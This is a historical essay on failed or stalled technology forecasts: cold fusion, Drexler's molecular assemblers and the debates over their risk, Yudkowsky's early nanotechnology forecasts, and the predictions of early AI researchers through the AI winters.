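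The panel was not entirely neutral, since its members included Koonin and Mark Wrighton, whose MIT group had found no excess heat. But its report was more cautious than Koonin's speech. Norman Ramsey, the physicist who co-chaired the panel, insisted on a preamble saying that nobody could yet categorically prove or disprove every claim. Even supporters admitted that the effect came and went for unknown reasons, so they could dismiss any negative experiment as one of the times it hadn't worked. A few reported bursts of heat also remained unexplained, although the panel never received a written account of the largest ones. The panel recommended no special funding but was sympathetic to modest support for careful experiments. The 1989 experiments refuted the claim that ordinary deuterium fusion was heating the flask. They did not refute the unknown process, but they left it without reliable evidence,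 and that has not changed since.

### Later tests

Utah's cold fusion institute closed in 1991 after failing to reproduce the original results. Voss (1999) reports in *Whatever happened to cold fusion?* that Pons and Fleischmann moved to a laboratory in France, funded by a Toyota subsidiary, that spent about £12 million before it closed in 1998. In 2004 the Department of Energy reviewed the field again at the request of cold fusion researchers. It found the claims no more convincing than they had been 15 years earlier, according to *Cold Fusion Gets Chilly Encore* (Physics Today, 2005).

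Google then funded a new attempt by researchers at several institutions who suspected that science had dismissed cold fusion too early. Their *Nature* paper, *Revisiting the cold case of cold fusion* (2019), reported no evidence of the effect, but they did not consider the case closed. McKubre had seen excess heat only when the palladium held more than a certain amount of hydrogen, and Curtis Berlinguette, a chemist in the Google-funded group, said in Discover's *What Is Cold Fusion?* that such conditions are hard to keep steady. This difficulty is a fair reason to try again, but supporters can also use it to explain any future failure.

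Berlinguette's group at the University of British Columbia published a positive result in *Nature* in August 2025. The researchers fired a beam of deuterium ions into a palladium target and used an electrochemical cell to load more deuterium into the metal. The loading increased the fusion rate by 15 percent on average. According to UBC Chemistry, one volt loaded as much deuterium as 800 atmospheres of pressure normally would.

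This result does not revive the 1989 claim, because the fast ions cause the fusion and the electrochemistry only gives them more deuterium to hit. Physicists have long known that accelerated deuterium nuclei fuse in a solid target. The 1989 panel noted this and explained that the method can't produce net power because most of the ions slow down before they fuse. Nature Asia (2025) reports that the new reactor released about a billionth of a watt for 15 watts of input. That is about 1,700 reactions a second by the earlier arithmetic. Pons and Fleischmann claimed over a billion times as much power, without a beam.

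Berkeley Lab (2026) advertises a related method, in which alpha particles from a radioactive source trigger fusion in metal loaded with deuterium. The method produces neutrons and protons at the energies expected from ordinary deuterium fusion, and the laboratory presents it mainly as a radiation source that users can switch on and off.

### A claim about the present

In its press release, the University of Utah claimed that fusion was already happening in the flask and predicted, without giving a date, that the discovery would be "relatively easy to make into a usable technology". Other laboratories could test the first claim immediately, and once it had failed, they had no reason to wait to see whether the prediction came true.

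Critics have no such opportunity with a deadline forecast. No experiment in 1955 could have disproved Bhabha's forecast that controlled fusion would arrive within two decades. Later setbacks made his date less likely, and an early success could have confirmed the forecast, but it could not fail until 1975. Cold fusion is therefore weak evidence of how often deadline forecasts fail, and it doesn't belong in a count of missed dates.

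Claims about the present can be settled quickly only when outsiders can test them. Cold fusion required cheap equipment and implied large numbers of neutrons, which any nuclear laboratory could look for. Helion's claim that it can recover electrical energy with unusual efficiency should also be measurable now, but a rival can't quickly build a copy of its reactor to check.

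## What became of molecular assemblers?

In his 1986 book *Engines of Creation*, the American engineer K. Eric Drexler argued that the laws of physics allow a molecular assembler, a machine that builds objects by placing reactive molecules one at a time, and that people would eventually make one. The tools to build or test such a machine did not exist then, and nobody has built one since.

### How an assembler would work

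Chemists usually make molecules by mixing ingredients in a liquid and letting them collide at random. An assembler would instead hold a reactive molecule at the end of a tiny arm and press it against a chosen spot on the object being built. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* compares the device to an industrial robot and to the ribosome, the part of a living cell that follows genetic instructions to join amino acids into proteins.

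Foresight Institute's *Is the Revolution Real?* describes one such step, which the computer scientist Ralph Merkle and a colleague calculated in 1998. The arm lowers a molecule with a reactive carbon atom at its tip onto a pair of atoms on a diamond surface, where the carbon forms new bonds. The arm then twists by 90 degrees, breaking one of the two bonds between the carbon and the rest of the molecule, and pulls away, breaking the other and leaving the carbon atom on the diamond.

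The arm has to be stiff, because heat makes everything at this scale shake. An arm of stiffness s typically strays from its position by √(kT/s), where T is the temperature and k is Boltzmann's constant. At room temperature kT is about 4.1 × 10⁻²¹ joules. An arm with a stiffness of 10 newtons per metre, a plausible figure for a short piece of diamond, would stray by about 0.02 nanometres. Neighbouring atoms in diamond are 0.15 nanometres apart, so the arm could reliably pick out one of them. An arm 100 times softer would stray by 0.2 nanometres and often hit the wrong atom.

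GiveWell's *Risks from atomically precise manufacturing* (2015) lists the main performance figures from Drexler's technical book *Nanosystems* (1992). Each device would perform over a million operations a second, and a factory would assemble a one-kilogram object in less than 10,000 seconds (under three hours). A kilogram of diamond contains about 5 × 10²⁵ atoms. If each operation added one atom, a single device would need 1.6 trillion years to make it. Finishing in 10,000 seconds would take about 5,000 trillion devices.

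The only practical way to make so many machines is to have other machines make them. In 1986 Drexler proposed assemblers that would copy themselves, and *Nanosystems* also described production systems that could double in under 10,000 seconds. At that rate, one kilogram of machinery could become a million tonnes in three and a half days, if it had enough energy and raw material. Such rapid growth led Drexler to expect very cheap goods, greatly extended lives and the settlement of the solar system, but also to warn that replicating assemblers "pose basic threats to people and to life on Earth". Journalists and novelists wrote more about the threat, especially "grey goo", a hypothetical swarm of escaped replicators that consumes the planet.

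By 1992 Drexler had replaced the swarms of assemblers in his proposal with a desktop factory, about the size of a microwave oven according to Foresight Institute's *The Ultimate Manufacturing Technology*. Fixed arms and conveyors inside it would join small parts into larger ones. Drexler explains in *Engines of Creation 2.0* (2006) that he had found tiny self-replicating machines needlessly complex and inefficient. No machines would roam freely, but a factory could still make the parts for another factory, so production could still double.

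### The dates

Drexler was more cautious about when assemblers would arrive than about whether physics allowed them. The Foresight Institute's *Paths, Pioneers, and Progress*, a chapter from a book he co-wrote in the early 1990s, calls the timetable unpredictable. The institute, which Drexler co-founded in 1986 to prepare society for the technology, later looked back at the dates its supporters had given. The table also includes a date from a 1995 *Wired* article, as reported in Eliezer Yudkowsky's *The Plan to Singularity* (2000), and one that Drexler and fellow researcher Chris Phoenix gave GiveWell.

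| Forecaster | Made in | Forecast | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drexler | 1994 | Allow 20 years for the benefits, 10 if worried about a rival | Both periods over |
| Drexler | 1995 | 2015 | Missed |
| Ray Kurzweil, futurist | 2005 | Most likely debut in 2025, wide use by the late 2020s | Debut missed |
| James Burke, historian of science | 2013 | Home kits from 2040, universal by 2042 | Pending |
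| Drexler and Phoenix | 2015 | Perhaps within ten years, given substantial investment and an agreed route | Condition not met |

Drexler's 1994 statement was advice on how to plan. He called both periods "conservative", which let him give two dates without choosing between them. In 2018 a writer for the Foresight Institute wondered whether the technology "always appears to be about 20 years in the future". Fusion researchers faced the same joke, but they could point to a measured energy gain that had risen for decades, while supporters of assemblers had no comparable measurement.

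### Fingers, enzymes and water

Chemists doubted the idea early. For *Critique of Nanotechnology*, Simson Garfinkel (1990) interviewed several at MIT. One of them, Robert Silby, objected that molecules vibrate and bend, so they would not behave like the gears and arms in Drexler's drawings. Garfinkel added that a lone atom would stick to an assembler's arm, and that the machine might not have enough energy to remove it. Drexler replied that assemblers would generally handle reactive groups of atoms, though he admitted that his language had sometimes suggested single atoms.

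Richard Smalley, who shared the 1996 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for discovering football-shaped carbon molecules, made similar objections in *Scientific American* in September 2001. He argued that an assembler would have to hold many atoms at once to control a reaction, but its fingers would themselves be made of atoms and would not all fit. He called this the "fat fingers" problem. He also described a "sticky fingers" problem, in which some atoms would bond to a finger and could not be released. According to the article's subtitle, such robots would never appear.

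In April 2003 Drexler sent Smalley an open letter, and *Chemical & Engineering News* published their exchange that December (Baum, *Nanotechnology*, 2003). Drexler wrote that he had never proposed fingers that hold individual atoms and that assemblers didn't need them. Enzymes and ribosomes in cells make precise molecules without fingers. Atoms in a reacting molecule stay bonded to their neighbours, so nothing has to hold each one separately.

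Smalley accepted that something like an enzyme could do precise chemistry, but asked how the assembler would obtain its enzymes and replace damaged ones. He also argued that enzymes work only in water and so can't build anything that water would destroy. Living things make wood and bone, but not steel or silicon crystals. An assembler that relied on enzymes therefore couldn't make a laser or a radio, and one that worked without water would need a kind of chemistry that nobody knew.

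Drexler answered that his factories would contain no enzymes. Mechanical arms would bring the molecules together, preventing most unwanted reactions by keeping the wrong molecules apart. In his last letter, Smalley agreed that pushing two molecules together would cause a reaction, but said it would usually be the wrong one. He thought the list of reactions that would work reliably must be "very, very short". He ended by accusing Drexler of frightening children, which The New Atlantis took as a sign that Smalley had given up on scientific argument.

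Smalley was wrong that enzymes work only in water. The Foresight Institute's rejoinder pointed out that chemists had shown in 1984 that some enzymes work in organic solvents, and a few act on vapours. But these enzymes are still far from being able to build a computer. Smalley's criticism of single-atom construction was also out of date, since Drexler had disowned that version in print eleven years earlier.

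His point about reliability was much stronger. Suppose an arm makes one mistake in 10,000 steps, about as good as a ribosome. A part that takes 100,000 steps would come out perfect only about once in 22,000 attempts (0.9999^100,000). Drexler expected assemblers to be as reliable as the switches in a computer, and his calculations supported that for well-chosen reactions. Neither man had done the experiments needed to find out how many such reactions exist and whether they would work as calculated. None of the specialists GiveWell interviewed in 2015 suggested that the exchange had settled whether the technology was feasible.

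In his open letter, Drexler reminded Smalley that Smalley himself had said scientists who call something possible are probably underestimating how long it will take, while those who call it impossible are probably wrong. Drexler did underestimate the time, but it is still unclear whether Smalley was wrong. The track record of other skeptics who said "never" doesn't settle that, because it is a question about chemistry.

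### Soft machines and hard ones

The British physicist Richard Jones offered a more useful criticism. In his 2004 book *Soft Machines*, he accepted that molecular machines are possible, because every cell is full of them. But the cell's machines are floppy and wet, and they use the constant jostling and stickiness that Drexler's rigid machinery would have to resist. Jones told GiveWell that he doubted researchers could use soft machines to build hard ones.

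Drexler wanted to start with proteins and DNA, use them to make a kind of printer that works in liquid, and use the printer to make better machines. Such a printer might place its material to within a nanometre, but the final factory needs about ten times that precision. The printer's parts would be too soft to position small molecules accurately. Drexler has described intermediate steps, but nobody has demonstrated them.

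In 2006, at the request of Congress, the National Research Council reviewed the idea in four pages of a longer report. According to GiveWell, its committee identified no specific error in Drexler's calculations, but concluded that nobody could reliably predict the speed, error rate or efficiency of such a factory. It recommended funding experiments to connect the theory to practice. Drexler welcomed the report as the informed judgement he had waited 20 years for. GiveWell calls it inconclusive, which is more accurate because the committee declined to rely on the figures that Drexler's forecast of abundance required.

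### Where the money went

The United States launched its National Nanotechnology Initiative in 2000 and soon spent billions of dollars on it. Drexler had made the word "nanotechnology" famous, but most of the money went to scientists working on very small particles, coatings and electronics. In his account, these researchers disliked being associated with robots that could devour the planet, and told officials that all his ideas were nonsense. The subject then became taboo for a decade.

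The history of the 2003 nanotechnology act supports part of Drexler's account, though he is not a neutral witness. An early version called for a study of whether "molecular manufacturing" was feasible. The final version instead called for a study of "molecular self-assembly", in which molecules arrange themselves without a mechanical arm to guide them. Chemists had already achieved this. The New Atlantis reports that an official of the NanoBusiness Alliance, an industry group, admitted asking Senator John McCain's staff to remove the molecular manufacturing study.

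By 2015 the initiative was receiving more than $1.5 billion a year, but the country still had no focused programme for building an assembler. The Foresight Institute's revenue in 2013 was about $814,000. Jones estimated that $150 million over ten years, about a tenth of the initiative's funding for a single year, would significantly enlarge the field.

Lack of money only partly explains why molecular assemblers did not arrive. The American fusion planners of 1976 had a sequence of machines with costs and dates, so they could say what a funding shortfall had delayed. Drexler's supporters had no comparable plan to fund in 2000, and the Foresight Institute and its partners did not publish their first technology roadmap until 2007. Jones believes progress was slow mainly because the science is hard. Drexler believes disagreement over feasibility kept researchers from working out a route. Both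 could be right, since few researchers are willing to build a career on a hard problem with no agreed route to a solution.

The evidence that nobody developed a path to molecular assemblers is therefore much stronger than the evidence that they are impossible. Their case most closely resembles a stall, but an unusually early one, because they have not passed the first stage, proof of principle. The flying car stalled later, after a working machine had failed to sell.

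### Nanotechnology as a threat to humanity

In the 1990s Drexler's ideas circulated among the Extropians, technological optimists who discussed longer lives, artificial minds and self-replicating machines on an email list. Concern spread much further in April 2000, when Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems, argued in *Wired* that people should give up research on some self-replicating technologies. In 2002 the philosopher Nick Bostrom published a paper on existential risks, the dangers that could end humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. He put deliberate misuse of nanotechnology first in a rough ranking of sudden catastrophes.

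Yudkowsky, then 20, had announced *The Plan to Singularity* to the Extropians on 1 January 2000, naming nanotechnology as the technology most likely to wipe out humanity, mainly through war. He proposed building a self-improving artificial intelligence before such a war could start, preferably by 2005 and at the latest by 2010. In case that failed, he suggested designing space stations where some people could survive. The Singularity Institute, founded that July to build the AI, later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which is now known for warning against building such systems.

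Yudkowsky interpolated from experts' guesses, including Drexler's guess of 2015, and gave nanotechnology a 95 percent chance of arriving between 2002 and 2020, a 65 percent chance of arriving between 2007 and 2015, and even odds of arriving by 2012. He soon moved the even-odds date to 2010 or earlier, citing reported breakthroughs and announcements of massive investment. If he meant the American initiative, that money paid for other things. The nanotechnology he forecast had not arrived by 2020, the end of his widest range, and it may never arrive.

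### Garfinkel's argument and the replies

By 2022 Yudkowsky was saying publicly that AI was almost certain to kill everyone. That June the AI researcher Ben Garfinkel published *On Deference and Yudkowsky’s AI Risk Estimates*, which uses the nanotechnology forecast as evidence about Yudkowsky's judgement. Garfinkel quotes a 1999 essay in which Yudkowsky guessed that nanotechnology would arrive "no later than 2010" and considered its deliberate misuse virtually certain. He also cites a 2001 prediction that Yudkowsky's small team would build an AI surpassing humans, probably around 2008 or 2010.

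Garfinkel argued that both predictions, like the later one about AI, expressed great confidence that something dramatic would happen soon. He concluded that people should give Yudkowsky's estimate of the risk no more weight than that of any other intelligent person who had studied the subject at length. He acknowledged that he had picked unfavourable examples and that Yudkowsky had been only about 20.

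Yudkowsky's defenders replied that he had long since disowned everything he wrote before 2002, and that almost anyone's youthful opinions would look foolish. Garfinkel answered that a forecast still counts in a person's track record after they disown it. He also thought a belief that someone had founded an organisation on was more telling than one expressed in a bad school essay.

Another critic questioned what a track record should measure, since people who open up new subjects make bold claims and get some wrong, while people who say little keep a clean record. The critic thought readers should correct for Yudkowsky's overconfidence but still take his ideas more seriously than most. Garfinkel agreed that Yudkowsky was unusually original, but denied that originality makes someone's probability estimates reliable.

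Yudkowsky had already discussed his early forecasts in a 2021 essay. He excused their lack of probabilities by saying that almost nobody in 1999 attached them to such predictions. That is a fair defence of the 1999 essay, but *The Plan to Singularity* did include probabilities, and they were too confident.

The episode is reasonable evidence that Yudkowsky was overconfident about timing when he was young. It is weaker evidence of a personal failing than Garfinkel suggests, because Drexler, the leading authority, had given nearly the same date, and Yudkowsky moved it a few years earlier. His warning about danger remains untested, since nobody has had an assembler to misuse.

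### What exists in 2026

Researchers can place individual atoms with a scanning probe microscope, which moves a very sharp tip across a surface. IBM scientists used one in 1989 to spell the company's name in 35 xenon atoms, and engineers in Sydney now use the technique to place phosphorus atoms in silicon for quantum computers. The tip is the closest equivalent to an assembler's arm, but the machine around it is enormous and slow. A microscope that placed one atom per second would be a million times slower than the assemblers Drexler proposed.

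Building with DNA is fast but lacks fine control. Researchers design strands that fold themselves into chosen shapes, making vast numbers of copies at once. A German team reported in 2018 that it could swing a DNA arm with electric fields. In 2017 chemists in Manchester built a molecular machine that moves a molecule between two sites and can make any of four products, depending on the instructions. This is programmed construction on a small scale, though the products are single molecules in a solution.

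Protein design has advanced the most. Drexler proposed it in 1981 as a route to molecular engineering, and in 2006 he wrote that making a new protein took weeks. Researchers now use AI tools to design proteins that bind to chosen targets.

Such proteins could help with the early part of Drexler's route, in which proteins attach components to precise points on a DNA framework. But an assembler must do more than bind a molecule. It must also move the molecule to a chosen place, make it react there and release it, then repeat the cycle millions of times with very few errors. Proteins are also too soft for the final stage. No laboratory has yet reported a programmable machine that builds even a small block of diamond this way.

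## What did the first AI researchers predict, and what went wrong?

The first artificial intelligence researchers had working programs to extrapolate from, unlike Drexler's supporters, who began giving dates for molecular assemblers before anyone had built any part of one. By 1957 computers could prove theorems in logic, play a fair game of draughts and design small electric motors. Several leaders in the field concluded that machines would match human thought within about a generation.

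### The Dartmouth proposal

*A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence* (McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues, 1955) gave the field its name. It requested funding to bring ten men to Dartmouth College in New Hampshire for two months. John McCarthy and Marvin Minsky later founded two of the leading AI laboratories. Their co-authors were Nathaniel Rochester, an IBM engineer, and Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory.

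In their 1955 proposal for the Dartmouth workshop, John McCarthy, Marvin Minsky, Nathaniel Rochester and Claude Shannon assumed that people could describe every feature of intelligence precisely enough for a machine to simulate it. They hoped to learn how machines could use language, form abstractions, solve problems that only humans could solve and improve themselves. They expected only "a significant advance" on one or more of these problems over a summer, though the proposal has a reputation as a promise to create AI in that time.

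Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh (*AI prediction case study 1*, 2013) call the Dartmouth proposal's predictions very wrong but find the proposal careful and plausible for its time. Computers already did calculations that only highly skilled people could do, and nobody had reason to suspect that understanding a sentence would be much harder. The proposal's clearest error was to underestimate the hardware problem. McCarthy and colleagues conceded that computers might have too little speed and memory to simulate the higher functions of the brain, but thought the major obstacle was that nobody could write programs that made full use of existing machines.

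### Four predictions for 1967

Herbert Simon, later a Nobel laureate in economics, and Allen Newell made the field's most specific forecasts with deadlines. With the programmer Clifford Shaw, they had written a program that found proofs in logic. In a 1957 talk, which Conversable Economist quotes at length, Simon made four predictions for the next ten years. *Simon and Newell's classic AI predictions* (Sullivan, 1997) compared them with events 40 years later, and the table updates that comparison.

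| Prediction for 1967 | Closest match |
|---|---|
| A computer will be world chess champion, unless the rules bar it | IBM's Deep Blue beat the champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997 |
| A computer will discover and prove an important new theorem | A program proved the Robbins conjecture in 1996 |
| A computer will write music that critics accept as having considerable aesthetic value | No agreed date |
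| Most theories in psychology will be computer programs, or qualitative statements about programs | Partly true from the late 1970s |

Deep Blue beat Kasparov by 3½ points to 2½. No title was at stake, but Kasparov was the best player alive, so the first prediction came true 30 years late. Vardi recalls in *Artificial Intelligence* that McCarthy dismissed the win because the machine relied on computing power rather than a deep understanding of chess, but Simon and Newell had predicted only the result. McCarthy had also been too hopeful about chess. In 1968 he told David Levy, the Scottish champion, that a program would beat him within ten years. Levy bet that it wouldn't, and he won the bet.

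When the prediction about a theorem came true depends on what counts as "discover" and "important". In 1976 two mathematicians proved the famous four-colour theorem, but they designed the proof themselves and used a computer to check cases. In 1996 a program found its own proof, though of a statement that a mathematician had proposed in the 1930s. AI systems have since proved theorems that are clearly important.

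Simon had some evidence for his music prediction in 1957, since a judge he trusted had found a computer's compositions aesthetically interesting. Forty years later, an audience at the University of Oregon mistook a program's imitation of Bach for his own work. But the prediction required the approval of critics, and much of the imitation's value came from Bach.

Psychologists were slow to adopt computer models partly because computers were awkward to use. Gigerenzer and Goldstein report in *Herbert Simon on mind as computer* that a leading Harvard centre ran its machine for 83 hours in an average week of 1965–66 and spent 56 of them on debugging and maintenance. The idea of the mind as a kind of computer spread widely only after personal computers reached laboratories in the late 1970s. Even then, few psychologists wrote their theories as programs, so the prediction came true only in its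 looser form.

The mathematician Richard Bellman objected to the talk at once. In their reply, *Letter to the Editor* (1958), Simon and Newell summarised his opinion of the predictions as "incorrect, irresponsible, and sensationalist". Simon never gave up the predictions. In an email exchange, *citation needed for your prediction about chess* (Rapaport and Simon, 1998), he called them "a highly successful exercise in futurology" and said he would make them again. He was right about where computers were heading, but each of the four predictions had a ten-year deadline, and none came true in time.

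### Twenty years, a generation, three to eight years

Simon's most quoted forecast was that machines would be capable, "within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". He first published it in 1960, so the deadline was 1980. Vardi dates it to 1965, when Simon reprinted it in a book, and AGIRecord's *Herbert A. Simon* therefore lists the deadline as 1985.

Muehlhauser (2016), who traced many early AI forecasts to their original texts, doubts that Simon meant machines with general human intelligence. Simon went on to say that people would keep the jobs in which they had a comparative advantage, such as driving earth-moving equipment and serving customers face to face. But comparative advantage only means that it is more economical for people to do those jobs, which can be true even if machines are better at all of them. The context therefore limits Simon's economic forecast, but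 not his forecast of what machines would be able to do.

Simon's other statements from 1960 also support the literal reading. *There Was No ‘First AI Winter’*, in Communications of the ACM, quotes him as expecting that machines would be technically able to replace people in every function of an organisation in "much less than 25 years". He also expected researchers to duplicate the brain's problem-solving abilities within a decade.

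Minsky gave looser dates. In 1961 he said machines "may" surpass people in general intelligence within his lifetime, which ended in 2016. In 1967 he wrote that within a generation "the problem of creating 'artificial intelligence' will be substantially solved". If a generation is 25 or 30 years, he expected this by the 1990s, and it didn't happen.

The most extreme forecast attributed to Marvin Minsky is probably not his. In November 1970, *Life* magazine quoted him as predicting "a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being" within three to eight years. The reporter, Brad Darrach, added that other researchers thought 15 years more realistic. Minsky denied making the statement and wrote a long rebuttal. Bert Raphael, who worked with Darrach on the article, said that many of its quotations were imaginary or badly out of context. Darrach also made factual errors, such as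 calling Alan Turing "Ronald" and describing a robot as nearly ready to explore the Moon when it could barely travel down a straight corridor.

Minsky later recalled agreeing with McCarthy's joke that an intelligent machine would take between four and four hundred years. Muehlhauser could not trace any version of the joke to before 1977, and it fits badly with what Minsky published in 1967. The *Life* quotation doesn't belong in a list of failed forecasts, but Minsky's real forecasts were optimistic enough to be included.

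### Thirteen ways to arrange three blocks

Many early programs solved problems by searching through possibilities. This approach fails when the number of possibilities grows much faster than the size of the problem, growth that researchers call a combinatorial explosion.

Toy blocks, a favourite test for early AI, show how this happens. If only the stacking matters, three different blocks can stand in 13 arrangements: one with none stacked, six with two stacked and the third beside them, and six with all three in a tower. The table gives the number of arrangements for more blocks, and the time a computer would need to examine them all at a million per second.

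| Blocks | Arrangements | Time to examine them all |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 13 | 13 millionths of a second |
| 5 | 501 | Half a thousandth of a second |
| 10 | 58,941,091 | 59 seconds |
| 20 | About 3.3 × 10²⁰ | About 10 million years |

Faster hardware barely helps. A computer a thousand times as fast could deal with only 12 blocks in a minute instead of ten.

The Dartmouth proposal described trying every answer as inefficient. Simon and Newell's solution was the heuristic, a rule of thumb that directs a program towards promising options. A very good heuristic for rearranging stacks of blocks is to put every misplaced block on the table, then build the required towers from the bottom up. It rearranges 20 blocks in at most 40 moves, without any search. But a person has to think of the rule, and it doesn't help a program translate Russian.

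James Lighthill, a Cambridge mathematician who reviewed AI for Britain's Science Research Council, singled out the combinatorial explosion as a general cause of disappointment across the field in the main part of Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues' *Lighthill Report* (1973). Programs worked when programmers had built in a great deal of human knowledge about one kind of problem, so these successes were poor evidence that a general method was close.

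In the early 1970s, theorists found a mathematical reason for the difficulty. They identified a large family of problems, called NP-complete, for which nobody knows a method that keeps computing time from growing explosively in every case as the problems get larger. According to Communications of the ACM, AI researchers found that their key problems were in this family or even harder. This made a single ingenious breakthrough unlikely, but it didn't show that machines could never match people, because people can't solve the worst cases either.

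### Small computers and small worlds

Early AI researchers also had far too little computing power. The IBM 701, which Rochester helped design, had 73,728 bits of memory, or about nine kilobytes. Minsky said in 1961 that its successor, the 704, might be as intelligent as a person in fairly broad areas if it had more memory, though he doubted it. The 704 carried out about 40,000 instructions a second. In 1997 the roboticist Hans Moravec estimated that matching human behaviour would take about 100 trillion instructions a second, 2.5 billion times as many. Such estimates are very rough, but even if Moravec's was a thousand times too high, the 704 was still 2.5 million times too slow.

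Data were just as scarce. Most of the field's leaders preferred to write knowledge into programs by hand, and those who wanted machines to learn from examples had few examples to use. The neural network that succeeded at labelling images in 2012 learned from about 1.2 million labelled photographs. One uncompressed colour photograph of 256 by 256 pixels would fill the IBM 701's memory 21 times.

Early AI researchers worked on problems small enough for their machines, such as board games, puzzles and blocks. This was a sensible start, but it made their methods look better than they were. A few blocks can be arranged in only a few ways, and a programmer can supply every relevant fact about them. A program that had to work in a kitchen or understand a newspaper would face far more possibilities and need more facts than a programmer could supply. Danny Hillis arrived at MIT as a student in 1974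 and found AI growing explosively. A few years later he saw that "the simple demonstrations turned out to be just that", because the methods did not work on larger problems.

The researchers also misjudged which tasks would be hard for machines. Seeing and moving require much more computation than chess and logic, a pattern now known as Moravec's paradox. Lighthill noted that robots in 1972 needed a great deal of computer time just to tell apart everyday objects of markedly different shapes. But people find chess and logic difficult and recognising a cup easy, so early progress on chess and logic made machines seem close to human intelligence.

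### What Dreyfus got right and wrong

Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher at MIT, made the most substantial criticism of early AI while optimism was still high. In *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, a 1965 report for the RAND Corporation, he compared the field's progress to climbing a tree to reach the Moon. He expanded it into a book, *What Computers Can't Do*, in 1972.

Dreyfus argued that people don't usually think by applying explicit rules to a list of options. A strong chess player notices the part of the board that matters and ignores most legal moves, and a listener uses the situation to work out what an ambiguous sentence means. Programs that had to examine options one by one would therefore struggle as problems grew, however well they did on simple ones. Muehlhauser thinks these criticisms were largely correct, and for roughly the right reasons. He adds that AI researchers hardly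 answered them and often misrepresented them when they did.

Dreyfus stated his conclusion too broadly. He often wrote that a task was impossible for a "digital computer", although other passages show that he meant a computer programmed with the methods of the time. His evidence supported only the narrower claim. Digital computers now recognise patterns and interpret ambiguous sentences very well, using neural networks that learn from examples instead of following handwritten rules. In 1967 a program called Mac Hack beat Dreyfus at chess. His opponents were delighted, but the loss was little evidence against his argument because he was an amateur player.

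Dreyfus was therefore right to doubt that the predictions would come true on time, but wrong whenever he wrote that they never would. *AI prediction case study 2* points out that computer scientists in 1965 had many reasons to distrust him, since outsiders who make predictions about a technical field are usually mistaken. They should still have considered that he might be right, and become less certain of their own forecasts.

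Some insiders expressed doubts. Shannon, who had signed the Dartmouth proposal, said in 1961 that recognising patterns and translating languages might need a new type of computer. Two years later he wrote that machines smarter than people were "a long way in the future", if they ever came. John Pierce, a research director at Bell Laboratories, heard Minsky's hopes for the IBM 704 and asked whether he would live long enough to see them fulfilled.

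### ALPAC, Lighthill and the first AI winter

In 1954 Georgetown University and IBM demonstrated a program that translated some 60 Russian sentences, using 250 words and six rules of grammar. The American government wanted to read Soviet science, and it spent heavily on machine translation over the next decade. A committee chaired by Pierce then ended this first boom.

In 1966 Pierce's committee, known as ALPAC, reported that nobody had produced a machine translation of general scientific text and that "none is in immediate prospect". It also judged machine translation slower, less accurate and more expensive than human translation. American funding then largely ended. Shannon had already explained the difficulty in 1963, when he said that a first-rate translation required at least a primitive notion of what the text meant, which six rules of grammar don't provide.

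The next setback came in 1969, when Minsky and his MIT colleague Seymour Papert published proofs that simple neural networks could not do certain tasks. Funding for neural network research soon fell to almost nothing.

Lighthill's review did similar damage in Britain. He spent two months on it and called the result a layman's "highly personal view". He approved of research on automation and on the brain, but saw little reason to fund attempts to link the two by building general-purpose robots. In 1972, respected scientists were still writing to him that a machine with all-purpose intelligence was possible in the 1980s, and he suggested comparing such claims with past predictions. The government then ended support for AI research at all but two universities, and confidence did not recover for almost a decade.

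Lighthill's review was less independent than it appeared. Agar (2020), in *What is science for?*, found that the Science Research Council had steered him before he began. According to *Communications of the ACM*, the council commissioned him specifically to justify withdrawing money from Donald Michie's laboratory in Edinburgh, the country's most important centre for AI. This bias is a reason to distrust his recommendations, but his technical criticism agreed with what AI researchers were finding themselves. He was too pessimistic about computers reading handwriting, which he thought "completely out of reach" but which neural networks were doing on cheques by the 1990s.

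Many histories describe the years from about 1974 to 1980 as the first AI winter, a period when funding for AI research and confidence in it fell sharply. In the United States, funding also fell because Congress, worried about military influence over universities, barred the Pentagon's research agency in 1973 from funding work without direct military relevance. The agency had been giving AI laboratories at MIT and Stanford generous funding with few conditions.

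Communications of the ACM argues that the AI winter of the 1970s never happened. The main American association of AI enthusiasts grew from 1,241 members in 1973 to 3,500 by mid-1978, much faster than computer science as a whole. These figures are good evidence that the field did not shrink, but weak evidence about how much money its leading researchers had, since joining a society costs far less than running a laboratory. Translation, neural networks and British AI did suffer cuts, so "winter" describes those areas fairly but exaggerates what happened to American AI in general. A later column in the magazine places the real winter after the 1980s boom in expert systems, programs that imitated a specialist's decisions in one narrow field.

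Confidence that machines would achieve general intelligence fell everywhere. McCarthy told a reporter in 1977 that AI needed "1.7 Einsteins and 0.3 of the Manhattan Project", with the Einsteins first, and that achieving it would take between five and 500 years.

### Did AI researchers always say "twenty years"?

A familiar joke holds that human-level AI, like fusion power, is always twenty years away, and the predictions of the British mathematician I. J. Good came fairly close to that pattern. In 1959 he guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take 20 years, multiplied or divided by 1.5, which meant between 1972 and 1989. In 1970, 11 years later, he expected a machine far more intelligent than any person in about 1994, give or take ten years, so his predicted wait had grown from 20 years to 24.

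Most computer scientists were less optimistic. In 1972, Michie asked British and American researchers in or near the field when computers would show adult human intelligence. According to Muehlhauser, 27 percent said within 20 years, 32 percent said 20 to 50 years and 42 percent said more than 50. Grace (2015), in *Michie and overoptimism*, notes that the median answer was 50 years, a longer wait than in almost every survey since. Respondents chose from only about five options, so some who answered 50 may have had 35 in mind. But the survey had more than 60 respondents, while the collection of published forecasts Grace compared it with has only 11 others from before 1980. Simon and Minsky are famous partly because confident people were more likely to publish a date.

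Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala found better support for the joke in 2012, when they analysed 95 dated forecasts. More than a third put human-level AI about 15 to 25 years away. Muehlhauser examined 65 forecasts by individuals in a later version of the collection and found them too alike to support strong conclusions. Eighteen came from a close-knit group of futurists that formed in the 1990s, including Yudkowsky, and 23 came from one blogger's interviews in 2011 and 2012. Only five were by the earliest AI scientists, and only three were made between 1971 and 1992, when researchers had largely stopped giving dates. The joke fits some of the founders and some later futurists, but not the field as a whole.

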